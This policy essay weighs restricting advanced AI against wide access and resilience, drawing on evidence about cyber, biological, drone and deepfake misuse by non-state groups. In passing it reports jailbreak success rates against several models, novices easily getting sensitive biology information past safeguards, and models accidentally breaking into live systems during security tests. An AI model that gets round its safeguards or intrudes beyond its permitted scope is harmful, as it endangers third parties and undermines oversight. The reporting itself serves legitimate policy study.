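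| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster or testing software | A partner uses it to build better models or plants a hidden weakness | Share general testing software without the sensitive tests |
| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can attack a network | The test reveals ways to improve a model, or details of the network | Test for false or biased content, or study how reliable tests are |

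Verification and protocols appear to be the easier areas, but Bucknall and colleagues do not tell governments to avoid the other two. The dangers also vary within each area. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, could uncover properties of a model that even its developer did not know about. In evaluation, a general framework for running tests carries much less risk than a test for hacking ability.

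Bucknall and colleagues rank only the risks and leave the benefits to later work. For misuse by non-state groups, some of the work they rank as riskier is also more useful. Each government would learn most about the danger from tests for biological and hacking skills, which are also the most sensitive. Testing for biased content is safe, but it won't show whether a terrorist could use the model to make a pathogen.

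A few low-risk projects bear directly on misuse. Two rival states could write common standards for protecting model weights without describing how any particular company guards its models, and those standards would make theft harder in both countries. The states could also develop ways for an outsider to check that protection without seeing the weights. A shared definition of an AI incident would let them compare their records of attacks. Reliable labels for AI-generated media would help armies in a border stand-off recognize a fake recording of a general, provided both sides trusted the method.

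The same reasoning applies to defensive tools such as Mythos, although they are not one of the four areas. Direct access would carry most of the dangers that evaluation does, because the user learns what the model can do and how to get the most from it. Sharing finished repairs carries few of those dangers, and it can protect a rival's systems quickly. When maintainers fix a flaw in Linux, Chinese servers can install the fix on the same day as American ones. The United States can therefore protect a rival's hospitals to some extent without giving the rival Mythos, and open-source projects already do this without any agreement.

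### Technology in return for restraint

A state that shares its technology might gain concessions as well as a safer neighbour. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes that a leading state share technology with a lagging rival in return for the rival's restraint. The proposal is modelled on the nuclear bargain, in which states that gave up the bomb were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. To limit misuse by non-state groups, the leading state might offer defensive AI to a rival that agreed not to publish the weights of its most dangerous models.

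Whether the bargain lasts depends on what the rival would lose by breaking it. Suppose the rival loses customers and influence worth 3 a year by showing restraint, and the leader offers it a defensive service worth 4 a year. If the leader can switch the service off, a rival that breaks its promise gains 3 and loses 4, so it keeps the promise. If the rival can copy the whole service on the first day, it can break the promise on the second and lose nothing, so a leader that foresees this will not make the offer.

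Most copies lose value as they age, so a deal is sometimes possible. If the service is worth 4 and a copy loses half its value in a year without updates, a rival that breaks its promise loses only 2 in the first year, less than the 3 it gains. For the threat to withhold updates to work within a year, the copy must lose more than three-quarters of its value. If the service is worth 10, a loss of just over 30% is enough. Because the copy gets worse each year, a patient government needs less pressure to keep its promise than one that faces an election or a crisis.

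A leading state that shares AI capabilities with a rival in exchange for restraint gives up less if the rival gains no lasting advantage. Warnings about new attacks are suitable because year-old warnings are worth little. Rented computing power is better still because the rival cannot copy it, but a training method is a poor choice because the rival keeps it for good. Model weights lose much of their value to the rival as newer models overtake them, but an old model may still be good enough for a criminal who steals it. Sharing weights could therefore create a new source of dangerous models, even if the rival restrains its own development in return.

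The offer must also be something the rival cannot soon build itself. Chinese companies are already building their own versions of Mythos, and each improvement reduces what Beijing would concede for access to the original.

A rival also has to believe that the leader will keep its promise. If Beijing sees a 70% chance that the service will continue, a service worth 4 to it has an expected value of only 2.8, which is less than the 3 it would give up by showing restraint. The power to cut off access gives the leader leverage, but the more freely it uses that power, the less its offer is worth. In June Washington cut off its own allies without notice. To persuade a rival, it would probably have to accept limits on its ability to do so again, such as a notice period or hosting the service in a third country.

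## The case for wide access and resilience

One reason to prefer wide access to supervised sharing is that a government that has downloaded a model's weights does not have to bargain over a notice period before losing access, because nobody can switch its copy off. Supporters of wide access also expect attackers to obtain dangerous capabilities whatever the great powers agree. If they are right, preparing hospitals, power companies and ministries for attacks matters more than guarding models.

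People hold this position for different reasons. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, takes catastrophic misuse seriously but thinks withholding advanced AI cannot work for long. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worry more about the powers a government would need to restrict access. Advocates of open-weight models stress competition, outside scrutiny and independence from foreign suppliers. They would not all treat a model that can help make a pathogen the same way. Toner, for example, would want to delay its open release.

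### A fixed danger gets cheaper

Toner (2025) replies to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that some groups will try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. She disagrees that the answer is to keep such models out of circulation indefinitely.

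Her argument depends on what a policy is meant to control. A frontier target is the most capable models at a given time. Training them costs more and more, so few organisations can do it and a government can track them. A fixed-capability target is a particular skill level, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but later ones reach it for much less. Terrorists need only a model good enough for the attack, so a policy against misuse has to target the fixed level.

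Suppose the first model with that skill costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by three-quarters each year. A rule covering every training run above $100 million would catch the first model and a rival that matched it a year later for $250 million, but not one that matched it after two years for about $63 million. After five years, the government would have to regulate runs costing about $1 million, which many universities and small companies could afford. These numbers are invented, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions a company that claimed to match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost after two years.

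Toner asks the reader to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium and enrichment over time. Inspectors could begin by watching large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner thinks AI does. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

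Toner still sees a place for chip controls in limiting how many organisations can train frontier models.

### The adaptation buffer

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Toner calls this lag an adaptation buffer when defenders use it to prepare, since they can learn from the frontier model what attackers will soon be able to do.

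Toner would lengthen the buffer in two ways. Developers already keep new frontier models private, and comparable open models follow months or years later. She wants to preserve that delay, and says her view is not far from that of advocates who only want to hold back open releases by a year or two. She also wants better forecasts, such as from trials measuring how much a model helps people make a bioweapon, so that work on defences can start sooner. If a capability takes 18 months to spread and the defence takes 30 months to build, attackers have a year before the defence is ready. Delaying open release by 12 months would close that gap, as would a warning 12 months before the capability appears.

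Much of the preparation involves no AI. Toner's examples include training for infrastructure operators, plans for economic recovery after a major cyberattack, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiles of protective equipment, and faster vaccine production. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens.

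Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less appealing to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For an attack on infrastructure, these might be international agreements to prosecute attackers, networks for sharing warnings, and spare capacity with plans for rapid repair. Because the effects multiply, three kinds of measure that each only halve the harm would together cut it to one-eighth.

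Resilience also changes the restriction game. If better defences cut the harm from 5 to 2, the game goes back to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states release and each loses 2. Ignoring the cost of the defences, the rivals should prefer that certain loss to a gamble between losing nothing and losing 5, unless they think joint restriction is more than 60% likely. And if a third supplier releases anyway, they lose 2 instead of 5 without having to trust anyone. But good defences also weaken the incentive for restraint.

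### The powers that denial requires

In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) respond to the journalist Derek Thompson's argument that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary limits on what companies may sell. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June order on Fable 5 fits this description fairly well, since it was an executive directive and customers who had not misused the model lost service because of it.

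Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every restriction. They regard chip controls as a modest intervention and think that testing models before release could give defenders time. But they fear that restrictions would escalate. Adversaries can match frontier models within months, so a government determined to keep a capability exclusive would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and might end up controlling where researchers can go. The next powerful digital technology would prompt the same demands. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop, a reasonable request that the nonproliferation proposals only partly meet.

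Advocates of wide access point to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. The government imposed export controls, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. But the precedent is weaker for biology than for software, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a model that can design a pathogen has a worse balance of beneficial and harmful uses.

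Kapoor and Narayanan's closest precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone has been able to download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. It is doubtful that this carries over to Mythos, which found flaws that automated tests had missed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models bring real improvements and that the transition will not be smooth. They recall that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites in the internet's early years.

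They also explain why governments neglect resilience. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities have to do the work, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. That explanation is plausible, but it counts against their proposal, because a government too disorganised for ordinary policy may also fail at resilience.

### What open weights offer

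Advocates of open models say that restrictions protect large companies from competition. Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues that AI policy too often confuses national security with protecting incumbents, and recommends spreading open-source tools for defence. Most hospitals could not bargain with a single supplier of defensive AI, but they would have a choice if there were several open models.

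Outsiders can also examine an open model without its developer's permission, and they sometimes find weaknesses. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) cites US government research on R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard techniques for defeating safeguards drew harmful responses from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American systems. Such scrutiny helps a developer improve its next model, but copies already in circulation keep their weaknesses.

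One argument for wide access is that it makes states less dependent on providers that can cut off a service. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) summarises the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who observe that a foreign closed model sends data abroad, escapes local oversight and can be withdrawn at any time. A closed model from a domestic company solves the first two problems, but the company can still end the service. Only a government that holds the weights can run the model offline and adapt it to classified data.

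Many users evidently value the independence that open models offer. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. But this independence is incomplete, because a ministry that keeps its downloaded model still relies on the supplier for the next one, and an attacker with a newer model could have an advantage over the ministry.

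Openness has already caused harm. Bernardi and colleagues cite fake intimate images of real people and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, thinks openness and safety are compatible, but that without much better standards every new release is an "uncontrolled experiment on the public". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which developers may publish more capable weights only after showing that it is safe in the circumstances. Toner could accept this as a way to add delay, but it would not help much if developers in other countries applied a laxer standard.

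### China's offer to developing countries

The Chinese government presents open models as a matter of fairness. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) called for open source and for help to developing countries to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". He also wanted laws and early-warning systems to prevent malicious use, but opposed the "overstretching" of national security, apparently referring to American controls.

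Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, separate from the places for security personnel that China offered in 2023. He also said China would set up application centres with regional bodies such as the African Union and give 30 countries an AI weather-warning system. Twenty-nine countries became founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Cheung and Wang compare to the development bank China founded a decade earlier. They note that the main benefit this time is access to models, which members can already download.

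These promises build on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), which offered joint laboratories, ten workshops by the end of 2025 and open-source communities built "in a responsible manner". A further plan in 2025 prioritised data centres, electricity and technology transfers for developing countries, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). *From innovation to deployment* says the 2025 commitments lack operational substance.

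Most of this would teach a country to use AI but do little to help it withstand an attack. The weather system may save many lives, but it will not restore a hospital's records after a ransomware attack. The 2024 plan comes closest to providing such help when it offers to share practices in testing AI and to address security risks jointly. If China wants to answer the objection that its open models arm criminals, it could respond more directly by providing recovery teams and security engineers to the countries that use those models.

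Developing countries have their own reasons to resist restrictions. Wang and Jiang, of a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, write that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models, while many developing countries face poor infrastructure and high costs. If the great powers also closed off open models, those countries would depend on whoever agreed to sell them access. They would also be vulnerable to gangs with stolen models, because their ministries would have no comparable tool. The Financial Times list of Glasswing partners includes no African or Latin American countries, which gives the complaint some support.

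Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Xi is betting on this resentment. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, Schaefer writes that countries that cannot afford American frontier models, and are wary of rules made by institutions they did not build, may find a Shanghai alternative attractive. Schaefer also sees a chance for China to make the world dependent on its technology. Zhang Huibin openly expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to accept Chinese technical standards too. A poor country may still prefer that dependence, since Beijing cannot take back the models' weights once they are released.

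### Beijing's own doubts about open models

In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide that often leads to technical standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The framework's drafters warn that open models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", and that extremists and terrorists may use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

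The drafters' remedies are less developed than their warnings. For open models, they recommend only better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to those built on it. To limit weapons knowledge, they recommend leaving sensitive material out of the training data. This is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a model is published, although a group that has the missing material could train the model on it.

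In 2026 the discussion moved towards restriction. At a roundtable convened in May by a court under the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology vital to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a "negative list" that would bar the publication of any weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. Huang's list targets non-state misuse much more directly than Chen's tiers, the strictest of which could equally cover a commercially valuable model that is of no use to terrorists.

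The commerce ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai covered both open and closed models. Officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two of the report's sources said any limits might apply only to future models. Later in July, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the most capable open models then available.

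In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. Open models bring China users abroad, investment and goodwill. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since the authorities already watch the domestic internet closely, but thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might. If so, China might restrict open models only after one had contributed to a serious attack, when its weights could no longer be recalled.

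China's October draft of export controls did not settle the matter either, since it exempted technology that was already public. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing an account linked to state television, that within a week the two companies had registered and obtained rights to open-source their technology and license it overseas. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as a reminder that Beijing can cut off access when it chooses (The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026)). That is a concern for any country that adopted Chinese models to escape American cut-offs.

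### When the defences take longer than the buffer

Resilience is hardest to build against biological attacks. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in a day, but a country needs years to build vaccine factories and a disease-monitoring network. If that takes five years and the buffer before attackers get the capability lasts two, they have three years in which the main defences are incomplete.

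Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs much more than information. The attacker must also obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skill, and governments can already interfere with each step. Screening DNA orders is much quicker than building a vaccine industry. But screening is also a form of denial, applied to materials instead of models, and it has the same weakest-link problem if one supplier abroad does not screen. The resilience position is therefore less opposed to nonproliferation than its advocates sometimes suggest. The two sides disagree about what a state can realistically keep from attackers, and for how long.

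Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has reason to wait whenever the defences are uncertain. Toner's limited delays take account of this. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. That may be true of a swarm of hacking agents, but a few weeks of advice from a model running on a modest number of rented chips might be enough to help someone produce a pathogen.

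Fragile states have the least capacity to adapt. If avoidance, defence and remedy each cut the remaining harm by half, the total reduction is 87.5%, but if each cuts it by only a tenth, the total is 27%. Published weights are available everywhere at once, so a developer cannot release them in Germany this year and in Malawi three years later. A delay long enough for rich countries to prepare may be too short for poorer ones. A government that follows Toner's approach would therefore have to consider poorer countries' readiness when it decides how long to wait, or pay to improve it.

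Supporters of wide access can argue that withholding advanced AI would not protect poor countries for long, and that open models are among the few defensive tools these countries can afford. This argument is persuasive for ordinary cybercrime, which poor countries already suffer and which will get worse with or without a treaty. It is weaker for a new danger that withholding the model could have delayed by another two years, especially if nobody uses the model to improve the country's defences in the meantime.

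Toner accepts that her strategy might fail. She writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval. Even a single threat could defeat the strategy if the buffer is too short or infrastructure operators find it extremely hard to change their practices. Researchers might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Denial would fail in that case too, because the models would already have spread. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about a breakthrough that makes training much cheaper, and expect the damage to be greatest where a government has relied on denial and neglected its defences.

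## How much harm non-state groups can do with AI

Whether Toner's buffer is long enough and how large *h* is in the restriction game both depend on what attackers can already do with AI, and on how much of that they could have done without it. A gang that would have robbed the same hospital with older tools gives neither Washington nor Beijing a new reason to withhold a model.

In tests of hacking and biology, models and their users do far more than attackers have so far done in the real world. Armed groups have done a great deal of damage with drones, but with drones that contain little or no AI.

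### Breaking into a test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to try to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through one of them, called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a route in.

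AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls and no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

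| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier tests. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest rating on its scale, and AISI agrees.

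The network had automated controls but, unlike a well-run company's, no security team to notice an intruder and respond, which made it easier to attack. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, roughly what an attacker would have after first breaking in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or human users, which leaves an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search. All the runs were on this one network, and even there, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since better prompting or more time might get more out of the same models.

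Results on existing products are less lopsided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in software and hardware that people use. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, which Irregular calls Elite.

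Almost anyone could afford $168, but that was the price with the cyber safeguards off, and an ordinary customer has to get past them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks for defeating its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Somebody who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent. But they aren't, and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely, so a persistent criminal's chance is hard to work out from the published figure. One answer is also far less help than the hours of uninterrupted work the model needed to take over Zero Energy.

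### Criminals, spies and students

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally broke into live systems outside the laboratory during security tests. They mostly used simple methods, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, which an attacker could have used without a frontier model.

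Deliberate misuse is better documented for Anthropic's models than for most others because the company regularly publishes accounts of the operations it shuts down. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) has separate case studies of criminals, North Korean workers and a Chinese hacker. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a shift in Claude's role in hacking "from assistant to orchestrator" and includes suspected state-sponsored groups among the users. The table lists the main cases, along with the most serious recent one that did not come from Anthropic.

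| Case | Who used AI | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Criminals | Targeted at least 17 organisations |
| Job fraud, 2025 | North Korean workers | Used AI to get and keep remote jobs at foreign companies |
| Spying campaign, 2025 | A Chinese state-backed group, in Anthropic's judgement | Targeted about 30 organisations and breached a few |
| Espionage, 2025–26 | A Russian-aligned group | Targeted more than 20 organisations |
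| Exploit workshop, 2025–26 | Chinese undergraduates | Turned software flaws into working exploits |
| Data breaches, 2025–26 | Criminals affiliated with the gang ShinyHunters | Broke into organisations |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Unknown | Disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days |

Only some of these cases count as harm from non-state groups. North Korea's workers earn money for their government, and the Chinese campaign was espionage by a state. Joint restriction would not stop either, because a government with its own models can keep using them. The students are non-state actors unless an agency directs them or buys what they produce. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic concludes AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. If so, investigators will also find it harder to tell the two apart, because they have often treated a skilful attack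 as a sign of a government.

The 2025 extortion campaign is the clearest criminal case. Its targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. That is a lot of victims for one operation, but ransomware gangs attacked hospitals long before they had AI.

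After a cyberattack, European Commission staff went without normal payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, writes that the attackers reportedly used Artex, a free hacking program that runs on AI. The Commission caused some of the disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution. It knew of no ransom demand and found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data. It has not named a culprit, and Cameron (2026), in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*, identifies the attacker only as an unknown individual or group. A week before the Commission confirmed the attack, the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

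*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine free hacking programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, which complicates any attempt to stop them by guarding frontier models. The weaknesses they exploit are not new, and the programs let a typical attacker do nothing that was previously out of reach. AI makes the work faster and cheaper, and the software can keep searching for weaknesses without a break. Defenders who are looking can easily detect this activity, at least until someone writes a version that is harder to spot. Ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen.

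Attacks that use AI may become more common without the total number of attacks rising, because gangs may be switching tools. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, at the start of November, experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. The NCSC nonetheless expects an increase soon, and the headline of its *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency has better information than almost anyone outside government, but this is a forecast, and calling for investment in security is part of its job.

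These records are incomplete and probably overrepresent careless people. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* summarises data on 832 accounts that misused Claude. About two-thirds used it to write malicious software, while only 6.5%, or about 54 accounts, used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The law firm points out that Anthropic can monitor only its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may avoid them for that reason. Pan and Cheng's *Unleashing AI for Peace* (2025) notes, in discussing weapons of mass destruction, that nobody can monitor what people ask a model running on their own computer.

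Criminals' own aims partly limit the harm they do. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what attackers want. A ransomware gang wants to be paid, and blacking out a capital city would draw a military and intelligence response without earning it more money. After the gang DarkSide caused fuel shortages in the eastern United States by attacking Colonial Pipeline in 2021, it announced that its goal was to make money and not to create problems for society. Terrorists have no such reservations, but they have generally been poor hackers. A group with a terrorist's aims and a skilled criminal's hacking ability would be new, and cheap AI help could most plausibly produce that combination.

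### Novices and pathogens

Researchers can't measure how much AI helps people make bioweapons by counting attacks, because there have been so few. They instead run controlled trials in which some people work with AI and others with only the internet.

In tests that score written plans, the advantage from AI has grown quickly. In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan an attack. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a language model. A year later, Anthropic ran a smaller trial with Claude Opus 4, in which people using the model scored 63% on a plan for acquiring a weapon and people without it scored 25%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would substantially help a novice, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.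 OpenAI also applied stricter safeguards to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on a wider range of computer-based biology problems and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. Four of the tests had comparable scores from experts, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

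The advantage from AI mostly disappeared in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with the internet alone. The participants spent the summer of 2025 on laboratory tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). However, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

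That range is too wide to settle the argument between great powers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.1% a year without AI, that an attack would do 5,000 units of harm to each state, and that AI multiplies the chance of an attack by the same factor as it multiplied success in the laboratory. The expected harm to each state without AI is 5 units a year. If that factor is 1.4, AI adds 2 units, less than the gain of 3 from releasing a model alone, and the restriction game remains a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 2.62, AI adds about 8 units, and joint restriction becomes stable. The best laboratory trial so far is compatible with both factors. It also used models from mid-2025, and AI can improve a lot in a year and a half. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy opened up in a few months.

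Making a weapon takes more than success at one task. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists, its own laboratories and several years with little police interference. Its attempts at biological attack in the early 1990s made nobody seriously ill, partly because its anthrax strain was harmless. The cult then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. AI could have told its scientists what was wrong with the strain, but could not have given them a better one or made it easier to hide their work. A present-day group would also have to find people who want to start an epidemic, which most political movements do not want to do because it may well kill their own supporters.

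Some specialised AI tools are a concern as well as chatbots. Chan singles out those used to design proteins, or viruses that carry genes into cells, because they might help someone make a pathogen more transmissible or more lethal. These tools help people who are already well trained, so we can learn little about them from trials with novices. Qi replies that they become most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily, so the danger again depends on place as much as on technology.

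Anthropic's 2026 report describes attempts to misuse Claude for biological research. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists them alongside work on conventional weapons and reports that the company shut them down. These attempts are evidence that some people with bad intentions ask AI for this kind of help, which sceptics have sometimes doubted. No biological attack has been publicly traced to help from AI.

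### Bombers and drones

People planning ordinary bombings have used chatbots. A soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to the police. The soldier died, and seven other people had minor injuries. The FBI said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May, killing himself and injuring four others, had also used an AI chat program to look up explosives. In both cases the chatbot appears to have worked as a faster search engine. The soldier had little need for it because of his training, and other bombers had relied on manuals and websites for decades.

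Armed groups have gained much more from cheap drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters on Iraqi troops during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Hamas used small drones against Israeli observation posts at the start of its attack on 7 October 2023. In the Sahel, al-Qaeda's affiliate JNIM began dropping explosives from modified drones in 2023, and Islamic State's West African branch attacked a Nigerian army base with armed drones in December 2024. A person steered these drones by video, or they flew to a set point by satellite navigation. Shops sell most of the hardware, and groups learn how to adapt it from one another's videos.

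Most drones that can pick out or follow a target by themselves belong to states. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces of Libya's recognised government had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to its operator. Russia and Ukraine both use software that keeps a drone on its target during the final approach after jamming has cut the signal. Insurgents would want this feature most, because jammers are the defence that poor armies can afford.

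Drones can also resist jamming without AI, and more cheaply. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can interrupt. Insurgents who can buy the cable have less reason to use onboard target recognition. AI would matter more if it let a few people launch dozens of drones at once, because skilled pilots are scarce and take weeks to train. For now, the supply of explosives, batteries and pilots limits most groups.

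Controls on frontier models would hardly affect armed groups' ability to use drones that recognise vehicles, because the recognition software is small, old and freely available. That ability depends much more on sales of drone parts and on the governments that supply these groups.

### Fabricated media

Criminals have made money from fabricated media. In early 2024, fraudsters in Hong Kong used a video call full of faked colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. Islamic State supporters have made news bulletins with AI presenters, but it is hard to show that the bulletins have attracted any recruits.

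AI-generated fakes have had little effect on crises so far. In March 2022, hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news site that showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Zelensky responded with his own video within hours, and no unit is known to have surrendered. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon pushed American share prices down by about 0.3%, but they recovered within minutes. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. It drew hundreds of thousands of views and some Indian news outlets repeated it, but the two governments had much better information about aircraft than social media offered, and they agreed to a ceasefire within days.

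Older fakes did more harm than recent ones, with worse technology. In 2017, hackers planted invented quotations from Qatar's ruler on the country's state news agency. Within two weeks, Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states cut ties with Qatar, and they kept up a blockade for over three years. American officials believed that the United Arab Emirates had arranged the hack, which would make it a state's operation rather than a non-state group's. The UAE denied arranging it. The quotations were plain text, and they worked because Qatar's neighbours already had a quarrel with it.

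In Gabon, the suspicion that a video was fake was enough to do harm. President Ali Bongo looked stiff in a New Year video at the end of 2018, after months of illness, and opponents called it a deepfake. Soldiers who tried to seize power a week later cited the speech as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Forensic analysts found no sign that the video was faked.

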